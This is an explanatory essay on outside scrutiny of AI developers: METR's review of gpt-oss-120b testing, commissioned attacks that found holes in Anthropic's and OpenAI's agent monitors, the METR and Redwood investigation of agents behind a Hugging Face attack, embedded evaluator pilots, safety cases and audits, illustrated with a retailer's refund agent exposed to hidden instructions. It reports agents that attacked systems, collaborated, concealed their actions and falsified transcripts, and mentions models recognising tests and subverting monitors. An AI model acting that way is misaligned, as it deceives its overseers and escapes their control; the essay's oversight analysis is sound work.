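OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a model that anyone can download and modify. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review its method for testing whether a malicious person could train the model further until it crossed a dangerous threshold. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about the experiments. The scope was intentionally narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public summary to OpenAI for approval. It is useful for readers to know that qualified people criticised the experiments, but the review did not assess the model's safety in general.

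Other commissioned work tests a control directly. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. In one, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same for three weeks at OpenAI, with a similar result. In three weeks, one or two people found holes that the companies had missed, which is a strong argument for testing any monitor before relying on it. The attackers were only looking for holes, so neither exercise measured what share of misbehaviour the monitors miss.

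Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of a finished model, shortly before its release, are not enough:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release.
- Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.
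- The model may recognise that it is in a test.

The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a security firm tests the support agent in June and an engineer raises the refund limit in August, the test results won't cover the change.

### Inspecting documents, settings and logs

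An outsider can learn more by reading what the company has not published. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR received existing internal materials and written answers, and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed the February 2026 section on automated research, METR also drew on evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this access can notice when a public summary sounds more confident than the private analysis. However, staff answers are still testimony, and even an honest employee may be wrong about which controls are running.

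To check that the documented controls are the real ones, the reviewer needs the live settings and the logs. At the retailer, she might export the settings herself on the day she arrives, instead of accepting a screenshot. She could then choose 50 refunds from the payment provider's list and ask for the email, tool call, carrier record and any alert or approval behind each one. She should also choose 50 refunds from the agent's log and look for them in the provider's list. She should choose both samples herself, because the retailer could leave out embarrassing refunds without altering any records.

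Inspection has limits even when the company cooperates fully. The reviewer cannot recover an event that nobody logged, and six months of records with no incidents do not show that the stop switch would work in an emergency. To check the switch, she would have to ask an engineer to use it while she watched.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research staff after the Hugging Face attack is a good example of inspection because its terms are public. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. METR says the agreement covered seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13, although the agents' misconduct had begun earlier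 and continued afterwards.

The two sides agreed that the investigators would not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. The findings therefore show how the agents behaved, but they do not confirm that any control now works as OpenAI describes it.

How the investigators got their data shows why the choice of sample matters. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion, a method likely to favour agents that took part in the attack. After the investigators reported this limitation, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for use of the main message board. To check the new set for completeness, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one.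 They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

This was a sensible check, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators could request data but could not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to that model either.

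METR had proposed broader access than investigators received at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which METR published the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The proposal would let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators received the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not run the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

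OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

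Critics argued that this investigation should not be called independent because OpenAI chose the period, limited the questions, controlled the data and could edit the result. They added that the investigators had a reason to please OpenAI, which could refuse to invite them again. Some critics thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when OpenAI excluded the earlier activity. Others wanted a law forcing companies to accept outside investigators after a serious incident.

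METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators still stand by their substantive claims, and they credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000. That is small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR had raised in the six months before the report. The investigators' need for future access probably threatens their independence more than the free use did.

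The critics are right about the structure, and "external investigation with an agreed scope" would be a more accurate label. But the report is good evidence for much of what it contains. OpenAI could keep things out and had no reason to add findings that embarrassed it, such as the falsified transcripts. Readers can therefore be more confident that the reported problems are real than that there were no others.

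### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders longer and broader access. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of that month, both companies also signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that commits them to independent external auditors or evaluators.

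Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-like access.

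OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The published terms differ a good deal. Details of Apollo's pilot come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Details of the six-week pilot come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

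| Pilot | Team and time | What evaluators can see | What stays closed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not announced | Evidence on one chapter of the August Risk Report | Most other material | Needs approval |
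| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates; staff without approval to talk | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December | A few models with their reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | Further access, unless OpenAI agrees | No results on internal-only models; other redactions possible |

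OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

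Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it some other way, so readers could miss the most useful evidence. If this rule had applied to a review of the June 27 alert, an engineer could have told Apollo why the test continued, and readers might have learned only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo is allowed to disclose a refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

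Several of the assessments could test a documented control. According to Mowshowitz, METR plans to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another test of the monitors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. None of the stated aims is to check whether staff respond to alerts as quickly as OpenAI now promises, though an evaluator with access to the paging records could measure that in a day.

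Embedded evaluators may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and will find problems only where they have time to look. This is a fair objection to any general assurance about Anthropic, but it matters less if the team thoroughly checks one control, such as the coverage of a monitor.

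Evaluators may also lack independence from the laboratory they assess. Anthropic's other evaluators include Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no settled funding system. Faculty may do careful work, but a reader should give more weight to the same conclusion from METR, which doesn't depend on Anthropic for other business.

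Deep access also creates a security risk, because anyone who holds a company's secrets becomes a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that demands good security from a laboratory should also publish evidence about its own security.

### Audits, safety cases and the law

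Some proposals would make outside checks more systematic. In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company does what its safety framework promises. Frontier AI auditing is broader because auditors with access to confidential information also judge whether the company's practices are good enough. This judgment matters because a company can comply fully with a weak framework. For example, if a framework promises only to fix gaps "promptly", an auditor who confirms that the company did so has learned very little.

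Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's safety claims one at a time, try to verify or falsify each, and report the result publicly. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this pattern with four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
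- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, so an evaluator with little time should probably start with the fourth. Similarly, other claims in Anthropic's August report depended on its first claim.

Claims like these can form the core of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used safety cases. OpenAI has begun to write them for AI training, and Transluce will be able to read some of the documentation. A safety case helps outsiders see which evidence supports which claim, and so where the argument would fail.

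The retailer could write a short one, claiming that hidden instructions cause no more than 20 wrongful refunds a year. It would support this with four claims: the agent receives about 365 injections a year, the model follows about 5% of them, the refund check misses about 80% of those, and the live agent has the same settings as the one staff tested. Disproving any of the first three would change the estimate, but the estimate would have no basis at all if the fourth were false. The fourth is also the easiest to check, because an outsider only has to compare two files.

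Illinois SB 315 will soon require large frontier developers to have independent audits. The value of these audits will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may inspect, and whether the developer's framework is specific enough for an auditor to tell when the developer has violated it. California's AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed in 2025, would create a public registry where AI auditors enrol and people can report auditors' misconduct. The registry would help buyers identify auditors, but being listed would not show that an auditor had done good work.

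None of this would give an auditor access to the retailer's payment service. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI may find out whether a model subverts its monitors, which the retailer should want to know, but the retailer still has to let somebody check its own refund limit. The table below lists controls that companies commonly document and the evidence a buyer could ask for.

| Documented control | Evidence that would confirm it | Who can obtain it |
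|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | Rejection of a test refund just above the limit; history of changes to the setting | Hired tester; auditor with read access |
| Staff approval of large payments | Approver and time for payments that the auditor picked from the payment provider's list | Auditor, including for a SOC 2 Type 2 report |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Attacks through every route into the live agent, with the numbers of attempts and successes | Hired tester; a customer may find single failures if the terms allow it |
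| Automated checks on every refund | A match between the check's log and the payment provider's list; an alert from a planted bad refund | Auditor with read access |
| Prompt response to alerts | Time from each alert to a decision, including false alarms | Auditor; embedded evaluator |
| Stop switch | A drill without warning, using the account of the engineer on duty | Company staff, with an outside observer |
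| No memory | The live setting; no effect on later emails from text planted in an earlier one | Auditor for the setting; customer for weaker evidence |
| Isolated test environment | Failed attempts to connect from inside by every known route; a log of outbound traffic | Hired tester with inside access; embedded evaluator |
| Fixed model version | The model name in each logged response, compared with the supplier's records | Auditor, with the supplier's help |
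| Cancelled credentials | Refusal of a harmless request that uses the old key | Company staff, with an outside observer |
| Monitoring of a developer's internal agents | The share of deployments covered, and the share of planted misbehaviour that the monitor catches | Commissioned attack team; embedded evaluator |
| Reply to flaw reports within three working days | The dates of a report and its acknowledgement | Any researcher who reports a flaw |
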